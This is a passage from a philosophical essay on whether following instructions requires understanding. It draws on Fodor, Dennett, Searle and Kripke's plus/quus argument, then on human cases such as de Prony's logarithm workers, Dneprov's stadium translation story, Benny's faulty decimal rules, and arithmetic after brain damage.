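The regress matters to psychologists' work because they often explain people's abilities by supposing that something in the head uses stored information. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), Fodor defends such explanations with a deliberately silly example. When we tie our shoes, Fodor writes, a little man in the head fetches a volume called *Tying One's Shoes* from his library, reads the instruction to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand, and pushes a button on a control panel.

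The obvious objection is that if we need a little man to read our instructions, he seems to need a smaller one to read his. Fodor first responds by adding more workers. The little man calls a shop foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who supervises workers with narrower jobs, such as searching for signs of a shoelace or bending the fingers of the left hand. This series can end if some jobs are *elementary*, meaning that they are primitive operations.

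Fodor says that the instructions explain the behaviour, and that the little man only stands in for mechanisms that psychologists haven't yet described. Mentioning him makes it plain that those descriptions are missing. According to Stich and Nichols, Fodor's may be the earliest philosophical account of explaining behaviour by knowledge that the person can't consciously access.

In a passage quoted in Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008), Dennett describes the same strategy in artificial intelligence. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the work among imaginary agents that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. Philosophers call such inner agents *homunculi*. The programmer then divides each agent into smaller and less clever ones, until he reaches agents that only have to pick the larger of two numbers. A machine can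 replace these. (Dennett has since changed his mind about how to treat homunculi.)

The words "less clever" are important because if the little man had to understand English as well as the whole person does, he would explain nothing and the regress would return. If each agent needs less understanding than the one above, the series can end after a few stages. For the sum, one agent might handle the method of columns, another a single column, and a third might only respond to 8 and 7 with 15. Lance Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, objects that a homunculus needs a brain to coordinate its abilities, and that this brain must contain another homunculus. This is true of a homunculus with abilities like ours, but not of one column of the toy machine's adder, which has no abilities to coordinate.

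Nizami's doubt is more reasonable if it concerns the whole system, at the top of the series. Dennett and the engineer who built the adder show how the work could be done by parts that understand nothing, but they don't show whether a system made of such parts understands English.

Whether Fodor answers Ryle is also disputed. He agrees with Ryle that speaking Latin well isn't a separate activity from speaking Latin. If it had its own instructions, Fodor says, there would have to be further instructions for doing *that* well, and so on. But he later acknowledged that he is in trouble if it is a mistake to give mechanistic answers to what Ryle considered conceptual questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle* refers to work by Julia Tanney, who argues that Fodor's lengthy responses fail. Fodor and Ryle may have been answering different questions. Fodor wanted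 to know what mechanism lets us tie our shoes, and an explanation of that mechanism can reasonably end at an elementary operation. Ryle wanted to know what we mean when we call a performance intelligent, and he could accept any mechanism Fodor found while denying that it was what we meant.

### Is "8 and 7 make 15" like switching on an adder?

Neither the clerk thinking of 15 nor the processor switching on its adder consults an instruction for doing so. What counts as a primitive operation also depends on the level of description in both cases. Adding is a single step for someone writing the toy machine's program, although the adder has a separate circuit for each column. Writing a 5 is a single step for the clerk, although it involves many muscles and far more nerve cells.

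Unlike the toy machine, the clerk can go back over the step if somebody challenges it. He can count on from 8 with his fingers or lay out 8 coins and 7 coins, so an operation that was primitive becomes one he does by a method. The toy machine can't break its addition into smaller steps like this, but an engineer could build a machine that did, much as she could build one that checks its sums against a stored table. The ability to go back over a primitive step therefore separates the clerk from the toy machine, but not people from machines in general.

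Wright would also point out that, unlike the adder, the clerk is trying to add and is willing to accept correction when he says "15." In section 220, Wittgenstein similarly says that his remark about steps already taken was meant to bring out a difference between causal and logical determination. A wire determines the adder's output causally. When the clerk says he had no choice but to write 5, he means that any other figure would have been wrong, not that he couldn't control his hand.

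But this difference lies in what the clerk is doing as a whole and in how he would respond to a mistake, not in the step itself. If he said "8 and 7, 15" in his sleep, the same association might produce the same words, but he wouldn't be adding the numbers.

### The step and the whole task

The comprehension premise therefore fails if it applies to every operation involved in executing an instruction, because some of those operations must occur without a prior act of understanding, in people as well as in processors. A philosopher can avoid the regress by treating understanding as part of the operation, but this doesn't show that the operation requires understanding.

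A narrower version of the premise applies only to the task as a whole. It holds that a person who adds 68 and 57 *because he was asked to* must understand the request. The regress doesn't refute this version, since the clerk's understanding of the word "add" may be a basic ability and not a further rule that he consults. He doesn't need a separate act of understanding for each figure or movement of the pencil.

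Wittgenstein mentions calculating prodigies who get the right answer but can't say how, and asks whether we should say they don't calculate. Such a prodigy might hear "68 plus 57" and immediately say "125", so the whole sum would be a primitive operation for him. He would still have to understand that someone was asking for a sum. If the clerk's colleague hands him the same request in Georgian, with the numbers written as words, the clerk can still perform all his primitive operations, but he doesn't know which to start with.

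## Whether people have access to the meaning of the rules they follow

The two requests for a sum that the clerk receives, one in English and one in Georgian, mean the same thing, so their meaning alone can't explain why he can act only on the English one. They differ in the shapes of the words and in the effect those shapes have on him after years of schooling. Most of us would add that the English words affect him as they do because he knows what they mean.

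Two arguments challenge the claim that people have access to the meaning of the rules they follow. The argument from mechanism is that a person's brain, like a processor, responds only to the form of signs. Kripke's argument is that no fact about a person makes it true that they mean one thing by "plus" and not another. If either argument is sound, people may lack access to meaning, just as calculators seem to.

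### The formality condition

Fodor sets out the argument from mechanism in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980), which Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. He starts from the view that thinking involves *mental representations*, states in the head that stand for things. Believing that Marvin is melancholy is then one relation to a representation with that content, and doubting it is another. Fodor adds a stronger claim, the *formality condition*, which says that mental processes have access only to the formal properties of these representations.

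A process is formal, in this sense, if one can specify it without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Fodor compares form to shape and admits that he can't define it more exactly. The argument runs:

1. Mental processes are computations on representations.
2. A computation responds only to the form of representations.
3. What a representation means, what it refers to and whether it is true are not part of its form.
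4. So mental processes don't respond to any of these.

Fodor illustrates premise 2 with a program by the computer scientist Terry Winograd that appeared to arrange blocks on request and answered questions about where they were. The blocks did not exist, but Winograd had put the machine's memory into the states it would have had if they did. Everything the machine "believed" was false, and this made no difference to what it did. Fodor calls it "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". He also thinks that a machine that answers a baseball question by typing "Robin Roberts, who won 28" has not referred to Roberts. The programmer may take the words to be about the pitcher, but the machine has no access to that interpretation.

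Eyes and ears wouldn't give a computational mind access to meaning either. Fodor compares the senses to devices that write symbols on a Turing machine's tape. The symbols depend on the light and sound that reach the devices, but later processes have only the symbols to work on, and would run the same way if a demon had typed them.

Critics can accept all this about computers and still deny premise 1. Fodor supports the premise by looking at how we explain what people do. Oedipus wants to marry Jocasta, who is his mother. He courts her when he thinks of her as "Jocasta", but he would not want to marry her if he thought of her as "my Mum". Both thoughts refer to the same woman, so what he does depends on how he represents her and not on who she is.

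This suggests that reference doesn't drive behaviour, but it leaves open whether meaning does. "Jocasta" and "my Mum" give Oedipus different information about the woman as well as differing in form, so a defender of semantic access can explain his behaviour just as easily by the difference in information. Fodor has a better case in Sam and Misha, who each think "I'm ill". Sam's thought is about Sam and Misha's is about Misha, so one may be true while the other is false. But they think in the same words and behave in the same way, so their behaviour seems to follow the form of their thoughts rather than the content.

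Fodor's arguments for the formality condition assume that psychologists could in principle perfect the kind of theory they were then developing. He allows that this assumption may be false, and he doesn't claim to have proved the condition.

### Brains as syntactic engines

In *An Overview of my Work in Philosophy*, Dennett (2010) recalls wondering, as a graduate student in the 1960s, how "stupid" neurons could together discriminate meanings. He kept concluding that a brain does what local, mechanical circumstances cause it to do, whatever its states may mean and whatever it ought to do. Evolution can at best produce brains whose mechanical responses are nearly always the right ones, given the meanings. Dennett therefore calls the brain a *syntactic engine* that can mimic the competence of a *semantic engine*, which would respond to meanings themselves.

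This version of the argument assumes only that nerve cells respond to whatever physically reaches them, so it doesn't need Fodor's inner symbols. If somebody shouts "fire", the clerk runs out because of a pattern of sound. He would run just as fast if a parrot had made the sound, but he would stay at his desk if the shout were a genuine warning in Georgian, which he doesn't know. A clock is a very simple syntactic engine, since its wheels respond to a spring and not to the hour, yet a good clock nearly always shows the right time.

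Dennett is convincing about what happens at any one moment, but over time meaning can affect which connections a brain has. The clerk's teacher marked "8 and 7 make 16" wrong because eight things and seven things don't make sixteen, and her corrections changed his brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske gave learning and natural selection a crucial role in producing states with genuine content. A machine's wiring can have a similar history, because an engineer who tests an adder against known sums will rewire it if it gets them wrong.

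Dennett describes our sense of dealing directly with meanings as something like a benign "user illusion". The term comes from computing, where the folders on a screen give the user a convenient picture of what the machine is doing. A user who says she has put a letter in a folder is saying something meaningful, but an engineer who opened the computer wouldn't find a folder inside.

### Searle's appeal to the brain

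Searle would deny that his understanding of English is an illusion. He knows at first hand that he understands English stories, and he used that knowledge as the control case for the Chinese room. Kurzweil argued that Searle's reasoning would show that brains can't understand either, because they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves.

Others objected that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour and should judge computers in the same way. Searle answered that he was asking what he attributes to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows that they have them. In his view, the brain's biology gives it causal powers that produce understanding, and a machine doesn't gain those powers by running a program. So he would reject premise 1 as an account of what understanding is.

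In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) asks how anyone could detect the powers by which Searle thinks brains produce minds. Searle allows that a device made of silicon chips might match a brain's responses in real time and still have no mind. Dennett replies that perhaps left-handed people's brains, too, only mimic the brains that produce real understanding, and asking left-handers whether they have minds wouldn't settle it. He also accuses Searle of confusing the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce consciousness of meaning.

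The example of the left-handers casts doubt on Searle's confidence about other people, but not on the clerk's confidence about himself. The clerk can tell that he understands "add", but he can't tell how he does it by reflecting on his experience, any more than he can tell that he has nerve cells. His experience therefore supports the claim that people understand, but it doesn't show that the processes behind his understanding respond to anything except form.

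Zenon Pylyshyn, another of Searle's critics, imagined chips gradually replacing the cells in your brain, each responding to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. He wrote that you would probably keep speaking just as you do now, but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. If that could happen, meaning might seem to contribute nothing to what people say. Searle could answer that understanding used to cause your words and the chips now cause them instead, as a pacemaker takes over from part of a heart. This answer is consistent, but Searle would be conceding that something without semantic access can produce the same speech.

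### Meaning as a relation to the world

Fodor says that when he thinks "Robin Roberts, who won 28", he is thinking about Roberts, but the machine that types those words is not. He attributes this difference to how he and Roberts are causally situated in the world. Philosophers call such accounts of content *externalist*. Roughly, a state in your head represents kiwis because it has a suitable causal connection with kiwis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a photograph of Turing, which is about Turing even if somebody mistakes it for a picture of another man.

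On such an account, thoughts with the same form can differ in content. Fodor imagines two lakes called Lake Erie and two thinkers who each think "Lake Erie is wet" about a different lake. Nothing inside either thinker has to indicate which lake the thought is about.

Externalism therefore doesn't refute the argument from mechanism. The clerk's thought about £57 can really be about money even though its relation to money isn't what moves his pencil. Externalism also doesn't limit meaning to brains, since a computer with the right causal connections could have meaningful states.

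### Plus and quus

The doubt so far has been whether the meanings of the clerk's signs can affect him. Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) questions whether the signs have definite meanings at all. Kripke presents the argument as Wittgenstein's, as it struck him, and doesn't claim it as his own view.

Suppose that the clerk has never before added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, he says 125. A sceptic tells him that, given what he meant by "plus" in the past, he should have said 5. Perhaps he meant *quus*, which works like this:

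- If x and y are both below 57, x quus y = x + y.
- Otherwise, x quus y = 5.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what made it true that the clerk meant plus, and not quus, by the word "plus". A satisfactory answer has to identify a fact about the clerk that explains why he *should* now say 125. If no such fact exists, more evidence wouldn't help. Even someone who knew everything about the clerk's past behaviour and experience would have to say which part of it settles what he meant.

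The clerk's past sums don't settle which function he meant, because they all involved numbers below 57 and so fit both. He may object that he learned a method, joining two heaps and counting the result, and not just a list of sums. The sceptic replies that he has only counted small heaps. Perhaps by "count" he meant *quount*, which is to count in the usual way unless the heap was made by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more things in it, in which case the answer is 5. Any rule the clerk cites to explain "count" will contain further words he has used only a limited number of times.

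Kripke rejects the argument that someone probably meant plus because plus is simpler. He says simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but it can't establish what the fact is, or create one if there is none.

Inner experience doesn't settle what the clerk means by "plus" either. Even if he has a special feeling whenever he means plus, that feeling, like a headache, doesn't determine what he should say about 68 and 57. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7 and you correctly answer 12, but your conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. On a Wittgensteinian view, that experience would be irrelevant to whether you had understood. A mental picture of the columns wouldn't settle the clerk's meaning, because he would still have to know how to apply the picture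 to new numbers.

The remaining possibility is that the clerk's dispositions fix what he meant by "plus". Even before anybody asked, he was disposed to say 125, not 5. But his dispositions don't cover very long numbers, and they include dispositions to make mistakes, the two points that Boghossian borrowed from Kripke. If they fixed what he meant, the answers he gave when he forgot to carry would be right. Kripke's main objection is that a disposition concerns what the clerk *would* say, whereas what he means by "plus" determines what he *should* say.

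Wittgenstein seems to have been untroubled by the idea that finite people can have infinite abilities. In a 1939 lecture exchange quoted by Livingston, he asked Turing how many numerals he had learned to write down. Turing replied that he would say ℵ₀, the mathematicians' symbol for how many whole numbers there are, if he were somewhere else. Wittgenstein agreed, but added that this didn't mean Turing had learned to write down an enormous number. Kripke's sceptic would ask what fact about Turing makes this answer true, given that he will write down only finitely many numerals in his life. Livingston takes Wittgenstein to locate the infinite in the technique people master rather than in a vast object they grasp.

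### Kripke on machines

Kripke argues that you can't answer the sceptic by building a machine that computes addition and saying, "I mean the function that this machine embodies." He says a program written on paper is just more signs, which the sceptic can reinterpret, and the physical machine doesn't help either, because it is finite and can break down.

The toy machine's eight-bit accumulator illustrates the problem of finitude. In binary, 200 is 11001000 and 100 is 01100100. Their sum, 300, is 100101100, which needs nine bits. The accumulator drops the leftmost 1 and holds 00101100, which is 44.

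44 is a mistake to a payroll clerk, but it is the correct answer to a programmer who wants numbers that start again at 0 after 255, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Some processors also raise a voltage on a separate wire when a 1 drops off the end. This doesn't decide between the two readings, because one programmer may use the signal as an error warning and another as the ninth digit of a longer number.

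The machine's outputs all fit the clock-like function, but they don't establish that the machine computes it, because many other functions fit them too. One of these agrees with the clock-like function for all numbers up to 255 and gives 5 if either number is larger. No test on this machine could show which of the two it computes, because its memory cells can't hold numbers above 255.

Breakdowns add to the problem. On Kripke's view, we can call the worn gate's output of 124 a malfunction only by referring to the program the designer intended. We forget this in everyday life because we usually know what the designer intended.

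The clerk's brain is also finite and makes mistakes, but it has no designer whose intentions could settle what he means. Natural selection is a poor substitute for a designer, because it could hardly have favoured plus over a function that differs from it only for numbers so large that none of the clerk's ancestors encountered them.

Dennett reaches a similar position, starting from Quine's argument that the evidence may not determine a single correct translation of a foreign language. Some philosophers hoped that an inner language of thought would supply the missing facts. Dennett replies that the inner language would need interpreting too, so the indeterminacy "carries all the way in". He isn't very troubled by this, because he thinks we are vanishingly unlikely to meet a person whose whole history fits two rival interpretations equally well.

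### Answers to Kripke's sceptic

An obvious way to repair the theory of dispositions is to consider what the clerk would say in ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention. Kripke objects that we have no idea what somebody would do if we stuffed his head with extra brain matter, and that he might go mad. Fodor replied in 1990 that physicists use the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if molecules were perfectly elastic. That seems a fair answer to Kripke's complaint that we don't know what the person would do.

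It is harder to say which conditions are ideal. If they are the ones in which the clerk adds correctly, the answer relies on the assumption that he was trying to add, which is what the sceptic questions. The same problem arises for the toy machine. If we idealise it by giving it as many columns as it needs, it adds 200 and 100 to get 300. If we instead give it eight columns that never wear out, it gets 44. Nothing about the machine makes either idealisation the right one. There is more reason to idealise the clerk by giving him extra paper, because he would ask for it himself if a sum ran off the page. But the sceptic will ask what makes his work on the extra paper a continuation of the same sum.

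On Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke accepts that no fact about the clerk, taken by himself, makes him mean plus. He instead explains when people are entitled to *say* that the clerk means plus. The clerk's colleagues say so if his answers agree with theirs often enough for them to trust him with the accounts. If he kept answering 5, they would stop saying it. This explains why we need to talk about meaning, but it doesn't supply the fact that the sceptic says is missing. Kripke deliberately avoids defining the right answer as the one most people would give. That definition would face many of the earlier objections, since a community is also finite and can make mistakes.

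Other philosophers say that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic fact, which we can't explain in terms of behaviour, feelings or anything else that isn't already about meaning. Boghossian defended such a view in 1989. Kripke had conceded that it might be irrefutable, but he called it desperate, because it leaves us with a mysterious state of a finite mind that covers infinitely many sums. The mystery is real, but the sceptic has shown only that meaning isn't any of the other things on his list, which leaves open that it is a fact of its own kind. The view is least useful for comparing people with machines, because even if meaning is basic, the view's defender still needs a way to tell which systems have it.

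In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), Hannah Ginsborg takes a position between reducing meaning to dispositions and treating it as a basic fact. She describes a child who has learned to count in twos and says 42 after 40. The child takes this to be what she ought to say next, although she can't state a rule and may not have the concept of adding two. Ginsborg calls this sense of appropriateness *primitive* because it doesn't depend on first recognising a rule. On her view, to mean plus is to be disposed to give sums and to take each answer to be appropriate given what came before.

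This partly answers Kripke's complaint that dispositions concern only what somebody would say, because the clerk says 125 and also takes it to be the right thing to say. But somebody who meant quus could feel the same about 5, so the clerk's sense of appropriateness doesn't settle whether he means plus or quus. His dispositions have to settle that, and they are still finite and include mistakes. Ginsborg's account is more helpful in explaining how the clerk differs from the toy machine, which wouldn't take its answers to be right or wrong even if a lamp marked "correct" came on with every total.

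### What follows if people are no better placed

People usually bring up these arguments when somebody says that a computer doesn't understand its instructions. The reply is that people are no better placed. If both lack semantic access, one could draw any of three conclusions, and each needs a further premise:

- *Neither people nor computers understand.* This follows if understanding requires semantic access.
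- *Understanding doesn't require semantic access.* This follows if people do understand.
- *Both people and computers understand.* This follows if people understand and computers have whatever their understanding does require.

The argument from mechanism gives little support to the conclusion that nobody understands. Fodor's premises are about processes, and he thinks a person whose mental processes don't respond to meaning can still have thoughts about Robin Roberts. No physical system could be Dennett's semantic engine. If understanding required being one, nobody would ever have understood a word, and it is more reasonable to reject that requirement. So if the argument from mechanism is sound, it supports the conclusion that understanding doesn't require semantic access, at least if semantic access means that each process inside a system responds to meaning.

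People and computers are both syntactic engines, but it doesn't follow that computers understand. A clock is a syntactic engine too, and nobody concludes that it understands the time. Fodor would also want the computer to have the right causal connections with the things its symbols are about. Dennett requires less, but still more than a program. The marks on a shopping list have meaning only because of what their writer intends, and many philosophers contrast this *derived* meaning with the original meaning of thoughts. Dennett denies that any meaning is original, and says that the right program is sufficient for derived meaning if it runs on a machine fast enough to guide a body through the world. He wouldn't count a computer made of beer cans and string as a mind if it ran the same program a million times more slowly.

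He also resists the demand for an exact point at which real meaning begins. He points out that every mammal has a mammal for a mother, but there was no first mammal with some special essence that its mother lacked. This is a good reason to expect borderline cases between a thermostat and a person, though it doesn't establish where a particular machine belongs.

If, as Kripke argues, no fact about an individual fixes what he means, we can't say that the clerk has an inner fact of meaning and the calculator lacks one. This doesn't show that the calculator means anything, or that people understand nothing, a conclusion Kripke regarded as intolerable. That conclusion would also undermine the sceptic's own argument, since he needs meaningful words to explain what quus is. Kripke proposes that whether to say that something means plus depends on how other people treat it. We trust answers from both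 the calculator and the clerk, but if the calculator wrongly displays 5, we replace its battery, whereas if the clerk says 5, we ask him what he thought we wanted.

Any of the four answers to the sceptic can restore the contrast between people and computers, but not always in favour of people. If ideal dispositions are enough for a person to mean something, they may be enough for a machine too. If meaning is a basic fact, the clerk may have it and the calculator may not, although the theory gives no way to test this. Ginsborg's answer separates the clerk from the calculator most clearly, because it requires an attitude that the calculator doesn't have.

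The reply about people therefore weakens one reason for using computers against the comprehension premise. Anyone who says that the processor executes its instructions without understanding them can't support this just by saying that it responds only to form, since the same may be true of the clerk's brain, so they have to point to some other difference. The clerk's signs are connected with money and goods, while the toy machine's patterns have only the connections that people supply. He can also take an answer to be right or wrong, and he has experiences, whatever part these play in understanding. If he finds a total of 44 on the payslip of a woman who earned £200 one week and £100 the next, he will know that somebody owes her money. An engineer could make the machine reject any total smaller than one of the numbers added, and it would then catch the same mistake without any idea that she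 had been underpaid.

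## People who carry out procedures they do not understand

A clerk can spot a faulty payslip because he knows what wages are. On a strong comprehension premise, anyone who executes an instruction must likewise grasp the purpose of the task or the concepts behind it. On a weak one, they need only know which act the instruction calls for. To test the two, we have to separate what particular workers, pupils and patients understood from what they didn't.

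### A factory for logarithms

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of new logarithmic and trigonometric tables. (Logarithms let astronomers and navigators replace multiplication with addition.) According to *The Tables du Cadastre*, he later recalled suddenly having the idea "to manufacture logarithms as one manufactures pins", by dividing the labour. Half a dozen mathematicians chose the formulas, a second small group handed out the calculations and collated the results, and 60 to 80 people did the sums. Roegel (2011) dates the computing to 1793–1796.

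The people in the third group only had to add and subtract, because de Prony used the *method of differences*. The squares of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 4, 9 and 16. The gaps between them are 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 more than the last. Anyone who has the first row of this table can therefore produce the others by adding:

| Row | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
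| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

To get a new row, the worker adds A and B from the row above to get the new A, adds B and C from that row to get the new B, and copies C. He does not need to know that column A contains squares. If the first row were 1, 2, 1, the same instructions would give 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 in column A, which are the numbers of balls in triangles with one to five rows.

The Danish textbook project *Den franske revolutions logaritmefabrik* explains that no column of differences for logarithms is exactly constant, but the last one is very nearly constant in practice. The workers received the first row and the last column, and worked back from these to the numbers for the published table. De Prony, in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, says that the third group filled in ninety-nine of the hundred lines on each sheet. He found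 this group the easiest to recruit because the only essential requirement was knowing the first two rules of arithmetic.

The English mathematician Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical calculators, reported in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that nine-tenths of the workshop's third group knew no arithmetic beyond those two rules, and that they were usually more accurate than the workers who knew more. He gave no error counts, so this is weak evidence that ignorance helps. But it is plausible, since somebody who recognises what a column contains may be tempted to take short cuts.

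More knowledge would also have made mistakes easier to catch. Suppose a worker writes 8 instead of 7 in column B of the third row but makes no other mistake. Column A then continues with 17, 27 and 39. Someone who knows that column A should contain squares can see at once that 17 is wrong, but the worker can find the slip only by rechecking his additions.

De Prony's own description suggests that these workers were a mixed group. He remembered "persons who had lived in very different worlds", many of whom had found a refuge in the workshop. Many accounts say that most of them were hairdressers who had lost their jobs when elaborate hairstyles disappeared in the Revolution. *The Tables du Cadastre* and History of Information's *The Tables of de Prony Are Finally Published* both repeat this, and the historian Ivor Grattan-Guinness called his 1990 study *Work for the Hairdressers*. Some of the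 workers may well have been hairdressers, but it seems safer not to say "most".

Whatever their former trades, these workers closely resembled Turing's human computer, who works without insight. They understood "add this number to that one" but could do their jobs without knowing what a logarithm is. This refutes the strong premise but not the weak one.

### A sentence translated in a stadium

Dneprov (1961), in *The Game*, imagined workers who could tell even less about what they were producing than de Prony's, who could see that they were making a table of numbers. Professor Zarubin invites all fourteen hundred delegates at a congress of young Soviet mathematicians to play a "purely mathematical game" in a Moscow stadium. He gives each of them a place on the grass and a personal number in binary. They receive binary numbers from their neighbours, perform a simple operation on them, and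 pass on the results. The narrator keeps only the first four digits, so when the man on his right says "one-one-one-zero-one-zero", he says "one-one-one-zero" to the girl in front of him.

The game lasts about four hours, and the delegates find it very dull. The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone knows what they were doing, and nobody does. He asks whether anyone speaks Portuguese, and they all laugh. He reads out a Portuguese sentence and tells them they translated it into Russian: "The greatest goals are achieved through minor but continuous ekkedt." The last word should have been "effort", but the girl next to the narrator had got bored and gone home early.

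Somebody objects that you can't carry out a task without understanding it, which is the comprehension premise almost word for word. Zarubin explains that the delegates had acted as the parts of a Soviet computer called the Ural. The Georgian delegation was the memory and held the program, the Ukrainians had the rules of grammar, and the Russians had the dictionary.

The objector is wrong if he means that the delegates had to know they were translating. But they did understand the steps they were carrying out. Zarubin had explained the rules three times and asked whether they were clear, and everyone had shouted that they were. A delegate who didn't know what "drop all but the first four digits" meant would have garbled the sentence, just as the girl did.

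Zarubin himself draws a broader conclusion, that machines can't think. A delegate called Golovin objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts, and that a thought is the joint product of many neurons. This is the systems reply, nineteen years before Searle's critics made it. Zarubin mockingly asks whether the air over the stadium was full of "machine superthoughts". This silences Golovin, but it is a weak argument, because a group can have a property that none of its members has. Fourteen hundred delegates could easily weigh ninety tonnes together, for example. But Golovin gives no reason to think that the stadium *did* understand Portuguese, and a correct translation wouldn't settle the question.

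### Benny's rules

The delegates and de Prony's workers got their rules from someone who understood the whole task, but Benny, a twelve-year-old American pupil, made up many of his own. *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes interviews with him about fractions and decimals. In IPI, or Individually Prescribed Instruction, pupils worked through printed exercises alone, and an aide marked their tests against an answer key. Benny had used the programme since second grade, and his teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics.

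Benny turned a fraction into a decimal by adding the top number to the bottom one and then putting in a decimal point. So 2/10 became 1.2, because 2 plus 10 is 12, and 5/10 became 1.5. By this rule 4/11 and 11/4 are both 1.5, and he saw nothing wrong with that.

His rule for adding decimals was to add the digits as if they were whole numbers, then give the answer as many decimal places as the numbers in the problem had in total. He therefore said that .3 + .4 is .07. He placed the point the same way when he multiplied, which is correct, and he got 3.2 for 8 × .4 and .024 for .2 × .3 × .4.

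That partly explains how he passed his tests, which required 80 per cent. Some of his rules gave the right answers to the questions on the page. A pupil can also do some of the exercises, such as writing 6 24/100 as 6.24, by copying the digits and adding a decimal point. When Benny fell short of 80 per cent, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match. He had learned, correctly, that the key might list 1/2 and reject 2/4, so he concluded that his other rejected answers were probably right too. He called the whole process "a wild goose chase".

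Benny follows rules in the full sense. He can state them, applies them consistently, and gives reasons for them, though the reasons are often strange. When he writes 3.2 for 8 × .4, he knows what he is supposed to do, but he seems to lack the concept of a decimal as a quantity. According to Erlwanger, Benny saw decimals and fractions mostly as patterns of symbols.

Benny's answer of .07 reveals his lack of understanding, and someone who holds the strong premise can point to it. But a better rule would have hidden that lack. If Benny had learned to line up the decimal points before adding, he would have got .7 and understood decimals no better. Understanding would have helped him notice that his rule was wrong. He began to notice when he measured people. He was 157.5 cm tall and his friend was 145.5 cm, and he knew that this made 303.0 cm in all, but his rule gave 30.30. Erlwanger says Benny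 seemed determined to find an explanation.

Erlwanger gave Benny remedial lessons twice a week for eight weeks. Five weeks later, Benny could write 8/100 as .08, but he still said that .3 + .4 was .07. He said that 3/10 + 4/10 was seven tenths, and explained the difference by saying that the second problem had no decimals.

Erlwanger used the single case of Benny to criticise a teaching programme, but pupils with faulty rules are common. In *Repair Theory* (1980), John Seely Brown and Kurt VanLehn argued that many wrong answers in subtraction come from procedures that pupils apply systematically, which they called "bugs" by analogy with faulty programs. One bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, even when the smaller digit is on top. A pupil with this bug works out 125 − 68 by taking 5 from 8 and 2 from 6, and gets 143 instead of 57. Anyone who thinks of subtraction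 as taking something away should suspect this answer, because it is larger than 125.

Brown and VanLehn propose that a pupil who reaches a step he can't carry out improvises instead of stopping. Suppose he has learned to borrow from the next column and is given 205 − 68. He needs to reduce the middle 0 by one, can't, and skips that step. The rest of the procedure then gives him 147 instead of 137. A processor doesn't improvise when none of its gates respond to a pattern, whereas the pupil made his mistaken repair because he was trying to finish the subtraction.

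A bug in someone's procedure doesn't by itself show that they lack understanding, though. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who, after brain damage, took the smaller digit from the larger although she understood numbers well. Dowker (2023), in *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, mentions a university student with a top grade in A-level mathematics who scored zero on a test of subtraction with borrowing.

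Some young children can count when asked but apparently don't understand what counting is for. Dowker describes a study of 80 four-year-olds that tested whether they could count objects and whether they understood that number words represent quantities. In the second test, some children counted out the objects and others just grabbed some. Of the children who were good at counting, 22 per cent grabbed objects without counting them out.

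### Arithmetic after brain damage

A pupil may understand a little more than he can show, but brain damage sometimes separates the parts of arithmetic more clearly. *Dissociations in numerical abilities revealed by progressive cognitive decline* (Cappelletti, Kopelman and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes arithmetical facts that people learn by heart, such as the multiplication tables, from procedures, such as carrying, and from conceptual knowledge, which is an understanding of the operations and their laws, for example that 3 × 5 and 5 × 3 must be equal.

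In *Arithmetic Facts Without Meaning* (1997), Margarete Delazer and Thomas Benke reported a patient who, according to Cappelletti and colleagues, still knew arithmetic facts but had lost conceptual knowledge. Someone in that condition might say that 7 × 8 is 56 without knowing that adding another 8 gives 8 × 8. Dowker describes a similar patient, with damage to the left parietal lobe, who could still do some exact calculations by rote but failed at approximate ones. She also describes an opposite case, "Mr. N", who couldn't reliably add 2 and 2 but could reject wildly wrong answers to additions, so he seems to have understood a good deal about sums he couldn't do.

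The split also occurs in dementia. The review *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* cites work on Alzheimer's disease in which patients still knew their multiplication facts but had trouble with arithmetical rules, a term that usually covers principles such as "any number times zero is zero".

Some people with *semantic dementia*, a disease in which people gradually lose the meanings of words, still answer questions from the multiplication tables correctly. Zamarian, Karner and colleagues (2006) question whether these patients know that seven eights are fifty-six or merely recite it, like a line from a rhyme. A correct answer doesn't settle this, because it would be the same in both cases, so one has to ask the patient to do something else with the fact.

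*On the dependency of division on multiplication* (Semenza, 2011) describes a patient, AG, who couldn't complete a multiplication by adding the number repeatedly, and didn't realise that this is what multiplying means even when the examiner suggested it. AG had strikingly lost the concept of multiplication, but was also very bad at getting products right, so the case doesn't show that someone can multiply well without it.

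A more surprising case is IH, a former banker with semantic dementia, whom Cappelletti and colleagues followed for about three years. The table compares some of his scores with those of healthy people; the arithmetic scores are from October 1997 to March 2000.

| Task | IH | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Naming 15 real objects | 0% | 100% |
| Defining 73 words | 0% | 99.5% |
| Single-digit addition | 98–100% | 100% |
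| Single-digit subtraction | 95–100% | 100% |
| Written addition of longer numbers | 96–99% | 99.4% |
| Written multiplication of longer numbers | 48–69% | 95% |
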